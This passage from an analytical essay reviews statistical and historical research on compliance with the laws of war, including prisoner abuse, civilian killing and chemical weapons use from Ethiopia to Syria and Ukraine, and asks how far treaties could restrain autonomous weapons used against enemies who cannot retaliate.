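| Ceasefires | 13 | 6 | 15 |
| Conduct at sea | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| Aerial bombing | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| The wounded | 2 | 17 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 6 | 17 | 62 |
| Civilians | 2 | 9 | 79 |

The ranking follows the amount of noise, as Morrow expected. Ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing fall between gas and the treatment of civilians because an officer, such as a ship's captain, usually makes the decision. Autonomous weapons resemble gas because an army has to buy, set up and deploy them.

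The worst violations were usually state policy. Of 281 cases in which the state was responsible, 57 reached the lowest level of compliance, compared with 4 of the 281 cases in which individuals were responsible. Individual soldiers would rarely violate a ban on autonomous weapons, but a government that decided to break it could do so on a large scale from the first day.

Violations that need special equipment were also more often one-sided. Among pairs with any violation, only one side was responsible in 69 of 121 pairs for gas, bombing and the sea, compared with 46 of 256 for civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property. The standard scores inflate this gap because they assume no violations at sea and some on land. Bombing has no standard score, and its violations were one-sided in 33 of 60 pairs. This is consistent with victims often lacking the means to respond, but the counts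 do not distinguish them from victims that had bombers and held them back.

A side that cannot retaliate in kind might break another rule instead, as the Japanese officers in Fukuoka did when they beheaded captured airmen. Morrow tested whether unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue went with unusually bad conduct by the enemy on another. Five of the 28 correlations were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction from what retaliation would produce. Retaliation across issues does happen, but it does not seem regular enough to substitute for retaliation in kind.

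### The effect of relative power

Morrow measures power by each state's share of the world's population, urban population, steel output, energy use, military spending and military personnel, reduced for distance from the fighting. Stronger sides complied less, but going from an even match to overwhelming superiority lowers a side's compliance by only about a fifth of the gap between one level and the next. The effect almost disappears if both sides had ratified the treaty.

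Morrow suggests that either moral restraint or audience costs could explain why treaties appear to restrain strong states. Bombing offers a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Strong states bombed, and no treaty on bombing was in force, so the cases without joint ratification include every bombing campaign. When Morrow leaves out bombing, neither the effect of power nor its reduction under joint ratification is statistically significant.

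National power is also a crude measure of the ability to retaliate. Two industrial states might count as equals even if only one had autonomous drones, and a much weaker state might have enough submarines to threaten its enemy's shipping. The small effect of power therefore does not show that the ability to retaliate matters little.

When Morrow looks at both sides together, unequal wars have fewer violations in total, but the two sides' conduct matches less closely. The second finding is not statistically significant when the assumed scores are excluded. Morrow says it is unclear whether there are fewer violations because the strong are restrained or because the weak cannot retaliate. The stronger side may be keeping the weaker side away from the people and places it might otherwise attack.

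Power has a clearer effect on timing. According to the draft's estimates, a side with overwhelming superiority typically commits its first violation in less than half the time an evenly matched side takes. Joint ratification does not noticeably change this.

### Cases in which only one side complied

Morrow's IILJ draft lists sixteen pairs in which one side complied fully on an issue while the other committed frequent major violations.

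| Issue | Complying side, with the violator in brackets |
|---|---|
| Aerial bombing | Ethiopia (Italy), Italy (Western Allies), North Korea (UN forces), North Vietnam (United States and allies), Syria (Israel, 1982) |
| Conduct at sea | In the First World War: Italy (Germany), Italy (Austria-Hungary), Greece (Germany). In the Second: Italy (Western Allies) |
| Treatment of the wounded | France (Germany, First World War), UN forces (North Korea), UN forces (China), United States and allies (North Vietnam), Israel (Egypt and allies, 1973) |
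| Chemical weapons | Belgium (Germany) |
| Treatment of civilians | Syria (Israel, 1982) |

In the nine bombing and naval cases, Morrow attributes compliance mainly to a lack of opportunity. The complying sides had few aircraft or did not send their ships where they could attack merchant vessels, so their compliance is not a sign of restraint. Their enemies' conduct is more relevant here. Italy in Ethiopia, the UN forces in North Korea and the United States in North Vietnam all had little to fear from retaliatory bombing, and Morrow and Jo scored the bombing by all three as frequent major violations.

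Morrow counts the other seven as decisions not to respond, and concludes that deliberate restraint in response to frequent major violations is rare. Two of the seven are doubtful. Morrow and Jo assumed that every state could make chemical weapons, so Belgium counts as having held back whether or not it could have used gas. Syrian and Israeli forces fought only in a limited area in 1982, and Morrow is unsure whether Syria belongs in the group. In the other five, armies kept treating wounded enemies decently although the enemy did not reciprocate. Medical care is an unusually favourable case for restraint, because an army gains little on the battlefield from mistreating people who can no longer fight, whereas autonomous drones could help it win.

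The list may also understate how often conduct was lopsided. It omits 22 pairs in which one side ignored the rule and the other committed only minor violations or rare major ones. Some of these pairs may show deliberate restraint, while others may reflect default scores given to armies that historians wrote nothing about.

### First violations against enemies who could not answer

States that broke a rule tended to do so early, as Morrow's model predicts. For a typical side, the chance of having committed a violation on a given issue was about 15 percent after a month and over 40 percent after a year. The daily risk fell by more than half within the first month. Once one side had committed a violation, the chance that the other would follow within five days was almost five in six. Some of these second violations may not have been responses, since both armies may have had the same plans from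 the start.

The model's other prediction about timing, that late first violations come from the side close to winning, did not hold. Morrow found nine serious first violations after at least a year of war. No violator was clearly winning. Two had the upper hand, five were in an even fight, and two were doing badly. So few cases give little support to either the model or the opposite view, that late first violations come from the losing side.

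Morrow then examined serious first violations that came much earlier than the statistics would predict, to see whether the violator had a special reason to expect a gain. The draft's text puts the number of these cases at seventeen in one place and nineteen in another, but its table has seventeen rows, so nineteen appears to be a slip. In eleven of the seventeen, Morrow judges that breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated.

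That is a broader category than victims who could not answer, but it includes several:

- In 1914 France seized German merchant ships. Germany could do little in return at sea because the British navy had its fleet shut in, and it lost almost two-thirds of its merchant shipping within a month to seizures and internment in neutral ports.
- Italy bombed civilians in Ethiopia from the first day of its invasion in October 1935. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to reply.
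- Japan used gas in China from July 1937, and China had none to match it.
- Germany destroyed much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion in June 1941 and was bombing Soviet cities by 24 June.
- Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft without loss early in the 1982 war in Lebanon. Syria's air force then stopped flying there, which left Israel free to attack from the air.

In the German and Israeli cases, the attacker removed much of the victim's ability to respond. An army with autonomous weapons could likewise destroy the enemy's drone workshops and control stations before relaxing its own rules. Even if both sides can retaliate when a war starts, that might therefore protect a rule for only a few days.

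In most of the other cases, one side had a different kind of advantage. France interned 45,000 enemy civilians in 1914, when far fewer French citizens lived in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Israel and Turkey broke or ignored ceasefires where they were stronger locally and could gain territory.

The six remaining cases show that a lack of retaliation does not explain every violation, because the threat of it did not deter some governments. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within days of Pearl Harbor, although its own merchant ships in the Pacific were vulnerable. Japan could have responded with its submarines but did not use them against Allied shipping. Germany abused Soviet prisoners from the first day of the invasion, even though the Soviet Union could also take German prisoners.

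Both of Morrow's lists contain only violations, so they show that strong states have often broken rules against enemies who could not retaliate, but not how often they kept them. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to record whether the victim could have retaliated for every pair of opponents and every issue, including in wars without violations. Morrow and Jo did not record this, except to note when a side had no means at all to commit a violation.

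### Missing wars and missing cases

The dataset includes no armed groups like the one in the hills, and it ends in 1991, before armed drones and the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Chilton adds that nearly every state has since ratified the main Geneva treaties, so membership no longer shows which states intend to comply. For a while after a new treaty on autonomous weapons, some wars would again be between members and non-members. In that respect, the twentieth century is a better guide to rules on AI weapons than to today's rules on prisoners.

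Errors in the underlying list of wars add some uncertainty. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* finds that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars in a later version of the Correlates of War list need a correction to at least one key fact, such as who took part, who started the war or how it ended. Morrow uses all three kinds of facts, though some of the errors concern wars before 1900. The observations are also not fully independent. Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War, for example, appears separately for each enemy. Combining states under one command reduces but does not eliminate this double counting.

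For the question of missing retaliation, the most serious gap in Morrow and Jo's data is the treatment of sides that had no means to commit a violation. They recorded a state's conduct on bombing as missing if it had no air force, or only a nominal one, and its conduct at sea as missing if no naval fighting took place. This makes sense for measuring compliance, since a state without aircraft deserves no credit for not bombing anyone. But Morrow's main analysis needs a score for both sides. If a state with bombers fought an enemy that had none, the pair is excluded on that issue, whether the state spared the enemy's towns or destroyed them. The estimates of how power and ratification affect conduct therefore omit some of the most one-sided cases, and the remaining data do not show which way including them would have moved the results.

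## Disputed findings on regime type, civilians and prisoners

Morrow found that democracies broke fewer rules once they had ratified a treaty, even if the enemy had not. This is encouraging for a group that cannot join any treaty. But some other political scientists who studied much the same wars found that neither democracy nor ratification helped the victims.

### The deliberate killing of civilians

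Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, measured how many civilians each side intentionally killed in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than non-members, even when the members were democracies or both sides had joined. Neither regime type, meaning how democratic a government is, nor ethnic or religious differences between the enemies explained the killing.

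Strategy did explain the killing of civilians. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill civilians when they believe this will force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when they had expansive aims. The researchers measured strategy by the percentage of the war that a side spent using it. The Boers fought as guerrillas for about 70 percent of their war against Britain, so they score 70.

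The result held without the world wars, without occupations, and when ratification was measured by one side's membership instead of both sides'. Still, death tolls in war are rough, which can hide a modest effect. The data also contain few democracies, since the median side scored −4.2 on an index from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Despite these limits, the effect of a treaty that prevented most deliberate killing should have been visible in the data.

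In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) draws a similar explanation from wars between 1816 and 2003. States target civilians when they are desperate to win a drawn-out war of attrition and save lives on their own side, or when they want to annex territory whose inhabitants might rebel. The paper's main example of desperation is the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War.

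Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, reports less favourable findings about democracies than Valentino and colleagues do. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in a war. In wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies, and perhaps more. They did not kill fewer in recent wars either. One reason may be accountability, since elected leaders who fear that voters will punish them for losing a war have an incentive to do whatever might win it. Capability probably matters too, because few states had the means to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants.

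In a one-sided war, however, this explanation suggests that civilians may be safer, because an enemy too weak to retaliate may also be too weak to make the stronger side desperate. *Targeting Civilians in War* (Downes) discusses the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which attacks killed civilians but were not aimed at them. Downes argues that quick victories over much weaker enemies let democracies win without giving up their principles.

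An armed group that cannot answer a state's drones in kind can often still inflict losses, perhaps holding out for ten years and killing a few soldiers every week. Valentino and colleagues found that long wars and counterinsurgencies were the most deadly for civilians, a description that fits this kind of conflict much better than it fits the Gulf War. A patrol that expects an ambush may also take little reassurance from the state's overall superiority. In *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri study Italy from 1943 to 1945, where an occupying army fought both the Allies and partisans. They argue that civilians were in more danger when the front was moving, because the occupiers then had poor information and unreliable supplies.

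Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that military strength can either reduce or increase killings of civilians. Weak armies control their soldiers poorly and find it harder to be selective about whom they kill. But a strong army does not protect civilians if the government has a strategic or ideological reason to harm them.

### Prisoners and the fear of retaliation

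The treatment of prisoners is a more direct test of what happens when one side cannot retaliate in kind, because a state that has captured nobody has no captives to mistreat in return. Wallace (2012) collected data on 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003 and recorded whether each side held prisoners from the other.

Wallace rated each captor's abuse as low, medium or high on six counts: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced military service, hard labour, and poor food and housing. The overall rating was the worst of the six. The main analysis includes only states that took prisoners and set their own policy towards them. It leaves out Belgium, for instance, which seems to have captured no German soldiers before it fell in 1940, rather than counting it as having treated prisoners well. Research assistants who independently rated the cases agreed about 70 percent of the time.

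With all other factors at their averages, a captor had a 31 percent chance of committing high-level abuse. The table shows how that chance changed.

| Factor | Chance of high-level abuse | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Captor is a democracy | Less than half as high | Yes |
| War of attrition | About twice as high | Yes |
| Captor wants to annex territory | About three times as high | Yes |
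| Enemy's own abuse is high instead of medium | More than twice as high | Yes |
| War took place after 1949 | 44 percent higher | Yes |
| Both sides hold prisoners | Lower, by about as much as for democracy | No, narrowly |
| Both sides ratified | Lower, but the size is uncertain | Only at the 10 percent level |
| Captor is much stronger | Little change | No |

When the captor had ratified but its opponent had not, prisoners fared no better, and the estimates lean slightly toward worse treatment. Ratification and the fear of retaliation therefore both seem to help somewhat, but the aims and course of the war predict abuse more reliably. Treatment of prisoners did not improve after the 1949 Geneva Conventions, although other things also changed in that period.

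When both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely than other states to commit high-level abuse. When the enemy held none, the estimate still favoured democracies but was no longer statistically significant. This is the most relevant result for one-sided wars, and it fits Peeler's argument about the United States, which treated Viet Cong detainees better than al-Qaeda detainees. The evidence is not strong, however, because the model that separates the two situations does not fit the data significantly better than the simpler model behind the table.

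Wallace also describes how prisoners were treated in the Second World War when both sides could retaliate and when only one could. Britain and Germany shackled some of each other's prisoners, but both feared further reprisals and eventually settled the dispute. Germany had little to fear from Poland in 1939 and treated Polish prisoners brutally. Allied treatment of German prisoners worsened at the end of the war, when Germany could no longer retaliate, though the Allies also had trouble supplying so many captives. Poland's inability to retaliate may not fully explain how Germany treated Polish prisoners, since Germany was just as brutal towards Soviet prisoners while the Soviet Union was capturing Germans.

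Wallace suggests that democracies spare prisoners but not civilians because they mostly fight abroad, so their enemies can capture their soldiers but can rarely reach their towns. If this is right, democracies treat prisoners decently partly because their own soldiers could be captured. An army that fights with drones operated from another continent would no longer have that reason.

### Why these results differ from Morrow's

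The studies overlap heavily in the wars they cover, so their disagreements come mostly from what they measure and how.

| Study | Conduct measured | Democracies | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentino and colleagues | Civilians intentionally killed | No difference | No difference |
| Downes, 2007 | Civilians killed | More likely to kill over 50,000 | – |
| Wallace | Abuse of prisoners, on three levels | Less abuse | Less abuse if both sides ratified |
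| Morrow | Compliance on eight issues, on four levels | Worst record if they had not ratified | Better conduct by democracies, and by others if the enemy had also ratified |

A death toll and a compliance scale can lead to different conclusions about the same war. Suppose a treaty stops an army from shooting hostages, but its air force burns down three cities. On Morrow's scale, the army's score improves on one issue and the air force scores badly on another. In a count of dead civilians, sparing the hostages barely changes the total because far more people died in the cities. Morrow's scale also has a worst possible score, so once a side has committed major violations on a massive scale, killing more people does not make its score any worse.

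Morrow's main estimates also combine eight issues, so a treaty could improve conduct on several of them and still do nothing for civilians. Some of the deadliest campaigns in Valentino and colleagues' data were aerial bombings, which broke no weapon-specific treaty because none on aerial bombing was in force.

The studies also control for different factors. Valentino and colleagues compare states in wars of similar length, fought with similar strategies and aims. If taking treaties seriously leads a democracy to avoid long sieges or give up a war sooner, this comparison leaves out that part of the benefit. Morrow instead adjusts for factors such as the death rate and who started the war.

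The studies also treat defenceless enemies differently. On bombing, Morrow's analysis excludes pairs of enemies in which one side had no aircraft. Downes excludes sides that lacked the ability to kill civilians, which should leave the stronger side of such a pair in the data. Valentino and colleagues keep all sides and adjust for the balance of military strength, because they consider the ability to kill civilians hard to judge objectively. Their data therefore include attacks on people who could not retaliate, which Morrow's omit, and treaties still made no visible difference. This is a reason to trust Morrow's result less for wars in which one side cannot retaliate, although an average over all wars can't show what happened in the most one-sided ones.

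Morrow's scale is the better guide to whether an army would comply with a rule on autonomous weapons. The work of Valentino and colleagues is closer to the question of whether the rule would reduce civilian deaths. Compliance might not reduce them, because a state could keep its autonomous drones on the ground for an entire war and kill just as many civilians with ordinary bombs.

### Whether states ratify only what they already intend to do

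All of these estimates of ratification share the problem that compliance with a treaty does not show that the treaty changed behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argue that this is often because the treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. For example, a landlocked country would comply with a treaty on submarines whether or not it had ratified it.

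Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, puts the problem into equations. In simplified form, a state joins if

a + (measured factors) + u > 0,

and it later breaks the rule if

b + (measured factors) + e > 0.

Here a and b are constants, and u and e stand for everything that researchers cannot measure, such as a government's commitment to the treaty's purpose. If governments with a high u tend to have a low e, the states that join are those that would have behaved well anyway, and an ordinary regression overstates the treaty's effect. If states instead join because they expect terrible wars, members will have more violations than their commitment would suggest, and the regression may understate the effect. The selection problem therefore weakens both Morrow's positive finding and the negative finding of Valentino and colleagues.

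Von Stein tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement, under which members promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. About four years before countries accepted the obligation, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, so they were already behaving like members before they joined. After correcting statistically for the unmeasured factors, von Stein found that membership made restrictions 13 percent less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein attributes 31 to 95 percent of the effect found by the usual method to selection.

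The political scientist Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate von Stein had criticised, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain the willing ones when they are later tempted. Countries that improve their policies before joining may do so because of the treaty, in which case the early improvement is part of its effect.

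They also dispute von Stein's estimates. When they reran the model assuming no selection at all, the estimated effect for countries in their first year without restrictions rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. Most of the gap between the two sets of results therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time. They add that one variable predicts membership almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

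Simmons and Hopkins then paired new members with similar countries that had not joined. Membership reduced the chance of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points in the year after joining, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. But they could match only 42 to 47 of 66 new members, and only on things they could measure. They used openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement as signs of political will. Matching would not account for political will that left no trace in such policies.

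Their technical criticisms are convincing, and von Stein's range of 31 to 95 percent is too shaky to apply elsewhere. The underlying worry remains, because neither method can rule out hidden motives. Nobody knows how much selection matters for the laws of war, so von Stein's figures serve here only as an illustration. In Morrow's estimates, democracies that had ratified alone scored 1.17 points better than democracies that had not ratified, which is most of one level of compliance. If selection explained 31 percent of that gap, 0.81 points would remain, a little over half a level. If it explained 95 percent, only 0.06 points would remain.

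Selection might be stronger or weaker for an AI weapons treaty than for the IMF. The IMF usually urges countries to accept Article VIII only after they have lifted most restrictions, and no institution would screen members of a weapons treaty in this way. But the United States, Russia and Israel have already voted against a call for negotiations, so willing and unwilling states began to separate before there was any text to sign. A country with no autonomous weapons gives up nothing when it joins, so its first years of perfect compliance will reveal little. A country with thousands of them would have to change its plans, retrain its troops and perhaps scrap equipment, so its decision to join would be a more credible sign of its intentions.

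Intentions can change, however. Von Stein's results suggest that once the conditions that led a state to join are gone, the legal commitment does little by itself. A government might ratify in peacetime, when it expects to fight an enemy with drones of its own, and ten years later be at war with a group that has none. If it joined to secure mutual restraint, that reason does not apply in the war it is fighting. Simmons and Hopkins would still expect its reputation to hold it back, but that depends on whether anyone whose opinion matters to the government is watching.

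### Pressure from allies and trading partners

Two studies by the political scientists Alyssa Prorok and Benjamin Appel examine third-party enforcement, again in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. In the first, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014), they argue that outsiders must be both willing and able to punish violations. They expected democracies to be willing, and thought allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organisations would be able because they could withdraw benefits. States that had ratified the conventions were indeed more likely to comply with the ban on targeting civilians if they had relatively strong democratic partners of these kinds.

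The second study, Appel and Prorok's *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (2018), examines treaty ratification by outside states instead of democracy. It finds that states killed fewer civilians when treaty members were more strongly represented among their allies and trading partners. A treaty might then restrain a state through its partners' membership, even if the state's own membership does little.

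This is consistent with Valentino and colleagues, because if ratification matters only for states with the right partners, its average effect across all states could be too small to detect. The mechanism does not require a victim who can retaliate, so this is one of the few findings in these statistics that could apply to the hills.

This evidence is also open to the selection problem, because states choose their allies and, to some extent, their trading partners. A government that shares its partners' values may spare civilians without fearing punishment. Both studies treat the strength of a state's partners as a sign that it expected punishment, but a government's expectations are hard to observe. Individual cases rarely isolate the effect of outside pressure either. In June 1998 Ethiopia and Eritrea accepted an American proposal to halt air strikes on each other, but both had been carrying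 out strikes, so each also had reason to fear the other's bombs.

The findings suggest that rules on AI weapons would restrain a state more effectively if its main partners had joined them. A protocol without the United States would only weakly restrain countries that rely on American weapons and markets, because the United States, the partner with the most to withhold, would have no treaty commitment of its own to defend. Great powers would be even harder to restrain, since few of their partners are strong enough to threaten them. A mid-sized democracy that buys its munitions from treaty members is the most likely to feel pressure to comply, provided its partners can find out what its drones did.

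### What regime type and ratification can predict

In a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate, whether a government is democratic is, alone, a poor predictor of how many civilians will die. The war's expected length and the government's expected losses are better predictors. A democracy that can win in a few weeks will probably not need to target civilians. If the war drags on and its own soldiers keep dying, these studies give no reason to expect more restraint from it than from an autocracy. Democracy more reliably predicts good treatment of prisoners, but the evidence for this is strong only when the enemy holds prisoners too.

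Autonomous weapons complicate the forecast because they offer another way to save soldiers' lives. A state that can send drones instead of infantry has less reason to starve or bomb civilians, but more reason to break a rule against using those drones. That temptation could arise at the start of a war rather than after years of stalemate. Desperation would then predict violations of an AI weapons rule less well than it predicts attacks on civilians, and even a short, easy war would not guarantee compliance.

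Ratification is most useful as evidence of what a government intends. It should raise expectations most if the state already has the weapons and its main suppliers and allies have also joined. The argument that ratification restrains a democracy even when its enemy is outside the treaty rests on roughly fourteen cases from Morrow, and an unknown part of the pattern in them is selection, meaning that governments that already intended to comply were more likely to ratify. This evidence justifies a somewhat more hopeful forecast for a democracy that has joined than for one that has not. For other governments, ratification alone is no reason to expect better conduct.

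## Chemical weapons against enemies who could not answer in kind

States first agreed to limit poison gas in 1899, and in the wars Morrow studied they obeyed the bans on gas and germ weapons more than any other rule. But since the First World War, governments that introduced gas into a war have nearly always used it on people who had no gas themselves. The victims' inability to retaliate may not be the whole reason, because some strong states spared weak enemies. Gas also works best on people without masks, who usually have no gas either.

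### From a conditional ban to an unconditional one

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. It does not ban developing, producing or owning chemical weapons (Simonen, 2017, *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law*). Iraq joined in 1931 with typical reservations, under which the ban applied only toward other members and lapsed against any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. Among states with such reservations, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, which each side enforced by keeping a stockpile it could use to retaliate.

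The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, dropped these conditions. Its members promise never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation for a chemical attack or against a state outside the treaty. They also had to declare and destroy their stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. The convention has 193 parties. It allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but bans their use "as a method of warfare" (Crowley, Dando and Jordt, 2024, *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict*).

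An AI weapons treaty modeled on the 1925 Geneva Protocol would not protect the group in the hills, since the group can neither join nor retaliate. One modeled on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention would protect the group's members in law, though not necessarily in practice.

### Gas attacks under the 1925 protocol

In the five campaigns below, the attacker had gas and the victim had little or none.

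| Attacker and victim | Treaty position | Victim's own gas | Scale of use | Outside response to the gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both had joined | None | Repeated air attacks, mainly with mustard gas | No punishment |
| Japan and China, from 1937 | Only China had joined | None to match Japan's | Repeated use over several years | American threat of retaliation in 1942, no punishment after the war |
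| Egypt and Yemeni royalists, from 1963 | Only Egypt had joined | None | About 40 attacks | Low-key American criticism |
| Iraq and Iran, 1980s | Both had joined, Iraq with reservations | None at first, a little by 1987 | About 2,540 tons, including use on the Kurds | UN statements that rarely named Iraq |
| Iraq and Iraqi Kurds, 1980s | Unclear in a civil war | None | About 5,000 dead in Halabja alone | As for Iran |

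Italy had joined the protocol without reservations, so the text gave it no excuse for using gas. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) reports that Italy instead cited alleged Ethiopian atrocities to present the gas as a reprisal. The League of Nations imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion, but its leading members did nothing further about the gas. Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it. In 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas on China, a rare case of a strong state offering to retaliate on behalf of a weak one. At the Tokyo trials after the war, nobody was held accountable for the chemical attacks in China.

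CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* describes how Egypt intervened in Yemen's civil war and used gas on royalist fighters sheltering in caves. The United States knew about the phosgene and mustard bombs but left the criticism to its arms control agency. Horschig and Tezcür attribute this caution to America's own use of herbicides in Vietnam.

Iraq's campaign is the best documented. Iraq told UN inspectors that it used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*. Iraq delivered them in 19,500 aerial bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 short-range rockets.

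Iraq escalated its chemical attacks in steps, using agents including tear gas early on and mustard gas and nerve agents later. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) links the escalation to military need. Chemical attacks were sporadic while Iraq was winning and became systematic once Iranian infantry began to push it back. After Iranian troops improved their protection, Iraq turned to civilian targets. A mustard gas attack on the town of Sardasht in June 1987 killed 130 people and injured 8,000, and the attack on Halabja followed nine months later. In 1988 Iraq also used nerve agents in the offensive that retook the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours.

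The UN Security Council said in 1985 that it was "appalled" by the use of chemical weapons, but it urged both parties to obey the law. It first named Iraq in March 1986, in a declaration that carried less weight than a resolution, and none of its resolutions during the war accused Iraq directly. The United States gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions. Asadzade thinks this passivity probably emboldened Saddam Hussein. The Wilson Center's account is more sceptical and stresses that Saddam distrusted Washington, which had little influence over Iraq's use of gas. The war doesn't show whether outside pressure could have restrained Iraq, because the governments that supported it did not make their help conditional on ending the use of gas.

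### Iran's limited response

Iran suffered chemical attacks for years and never replied on a comparable scale. This restraint may have been principled, as constructivists would expect. Ayatollah Khomeini and other senior clerics said that Islam forbade such weapons, and Iran first responded by asking for international condemnation of Iraq.

But Iran had no chemical weapons when the war began. Simonen, drawing on the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that Iran in all likelihood could not retaliate between 1984 and 1987. It could barely protect its own troops. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* describes how 5,000 cheap respirators ordered from East Germany turned out to be half-masks for paint sprayers. South Korean masks lasted 15 minutes in the field.

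By the end of 1987 Iran may have had enough gas to matter militarily, but Iraq was soon able to hit Tehran with missiles, and Iranian leaders feared that the next ones would carry chemical warheads. An Iranian reply would have started an exchange that Iran could not win. When Iran accepted the ceasefire in 1988, one reason it gave was that it lacked the technology to retaliate in kind. Khomeini's letter on the decision also cited Iraq's chemical weapons.

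Religious objections may have delayed Iran's programme, but they did not prevent it. In December 1987 Prime Minister Mousavi announced that Iran was producing chemical weapons, then said that it would make them only when Islam allowed it and necessity required it. Iran supplied chemical weapons to Libya at about the same time, according to American, Egyptian and Iraqi intelligence. Libya used Iranian-supplied bombs on Chadian troops, who had no gas either. In 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 mustard shells and eight bombs with Persian markings. Supplying gas to an ally at war suggests that Iran's government did not reject it on principle.

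Whether Iran itself used gas remains disputed. The US State Department alleges that Iran fired chemical mortar rounds near Basra in 1987, and Simonen cites a scholar who reports that Iranian troops had used captured Iraqi chemical weapons by 1984. Zanders thinks Iran probably used chemical weapons sporadically. Iraq had a motive to exaggerate Iranian use, since its reservation to the Geneva Protocol released it from the ban if Iran violated it.

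So Iran's restraint is weak evidence that norms restrain states. A lack of means explains most of that restraint up to 1987, and fear of escalation can explain much of the rest.

### Syria and Ukraine under the 1993 convention

Syria had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol in 1968 but was still outside the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention on 21 August 2013, when its army killed an estimated 1,400 people with sarin in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Under the threat of American strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention that autumn and agreed to give up its stockpile, but it then dropped improvised chlorine bombs for years.

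The fullest count comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, classify 349 of 519 reported attacks as confirmed. The lowest of three confidence levels requires only one primary source, such as a medical charity or a rescue organisation. The highest requires, for example, confirmation by UN or OPCW investigators. The researchers suspect that they missed many attacks in areas that the Islamic State held, where few people could report them.

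The dataset names the Syrian government, the Islamic State or rebels as the perpetrator. GPPi's *The Scale and Logic of Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* attributes more than 336 attacks to the government. If that figure and the 349 come from the same version of the data, the government was responsible for at least 96 percent of the attacks. The researchers sorted attacks by type of munition and established who was responsible for a few well-documented examples of each type, rather than investigating each attack separately. This method is fairly reliable for bombs dropped from helicopters, because the rebels had no air force, but less so for improvised munitions fired from the ground.

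Outsiders did more about Syria than about any of the earlier cases. They removed the declared stockpile, and the United States carried out two rounds of punitive strikes. Yet CSIS found that Assad could use chlorine with relative impunity, while sarin provoked swift condemnation. This fits the model in which a government weighs the expected penalty. Assad kept using gas, but mostly the kind that carried a smaller penalty. The last generation of air-dropped chlorine bombs dates from 2016 to 2018, so these attacks ended around the time of the second American strikes. By then, however, Assad had also won back much of the country.

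Chemical weapons caused a tiny share of the war's deaths, but GPPi argues that they mattered because they could break the will of communities that had held out under conventional bombing. Fighters who could not respond with gas, and often had no masks, had little reason to think the attacks would stop.

In Ukraine, the main agent is tear gas. In November 2026, Ukraine circulated a report about a grenade that a drone had dropped into a trench in September 2024. OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the scene, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls Ukraine's investigation the first to link the gas to the Russian military. Part of the evidence is a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia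 denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy dismissed the video post as a fabrication, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026).

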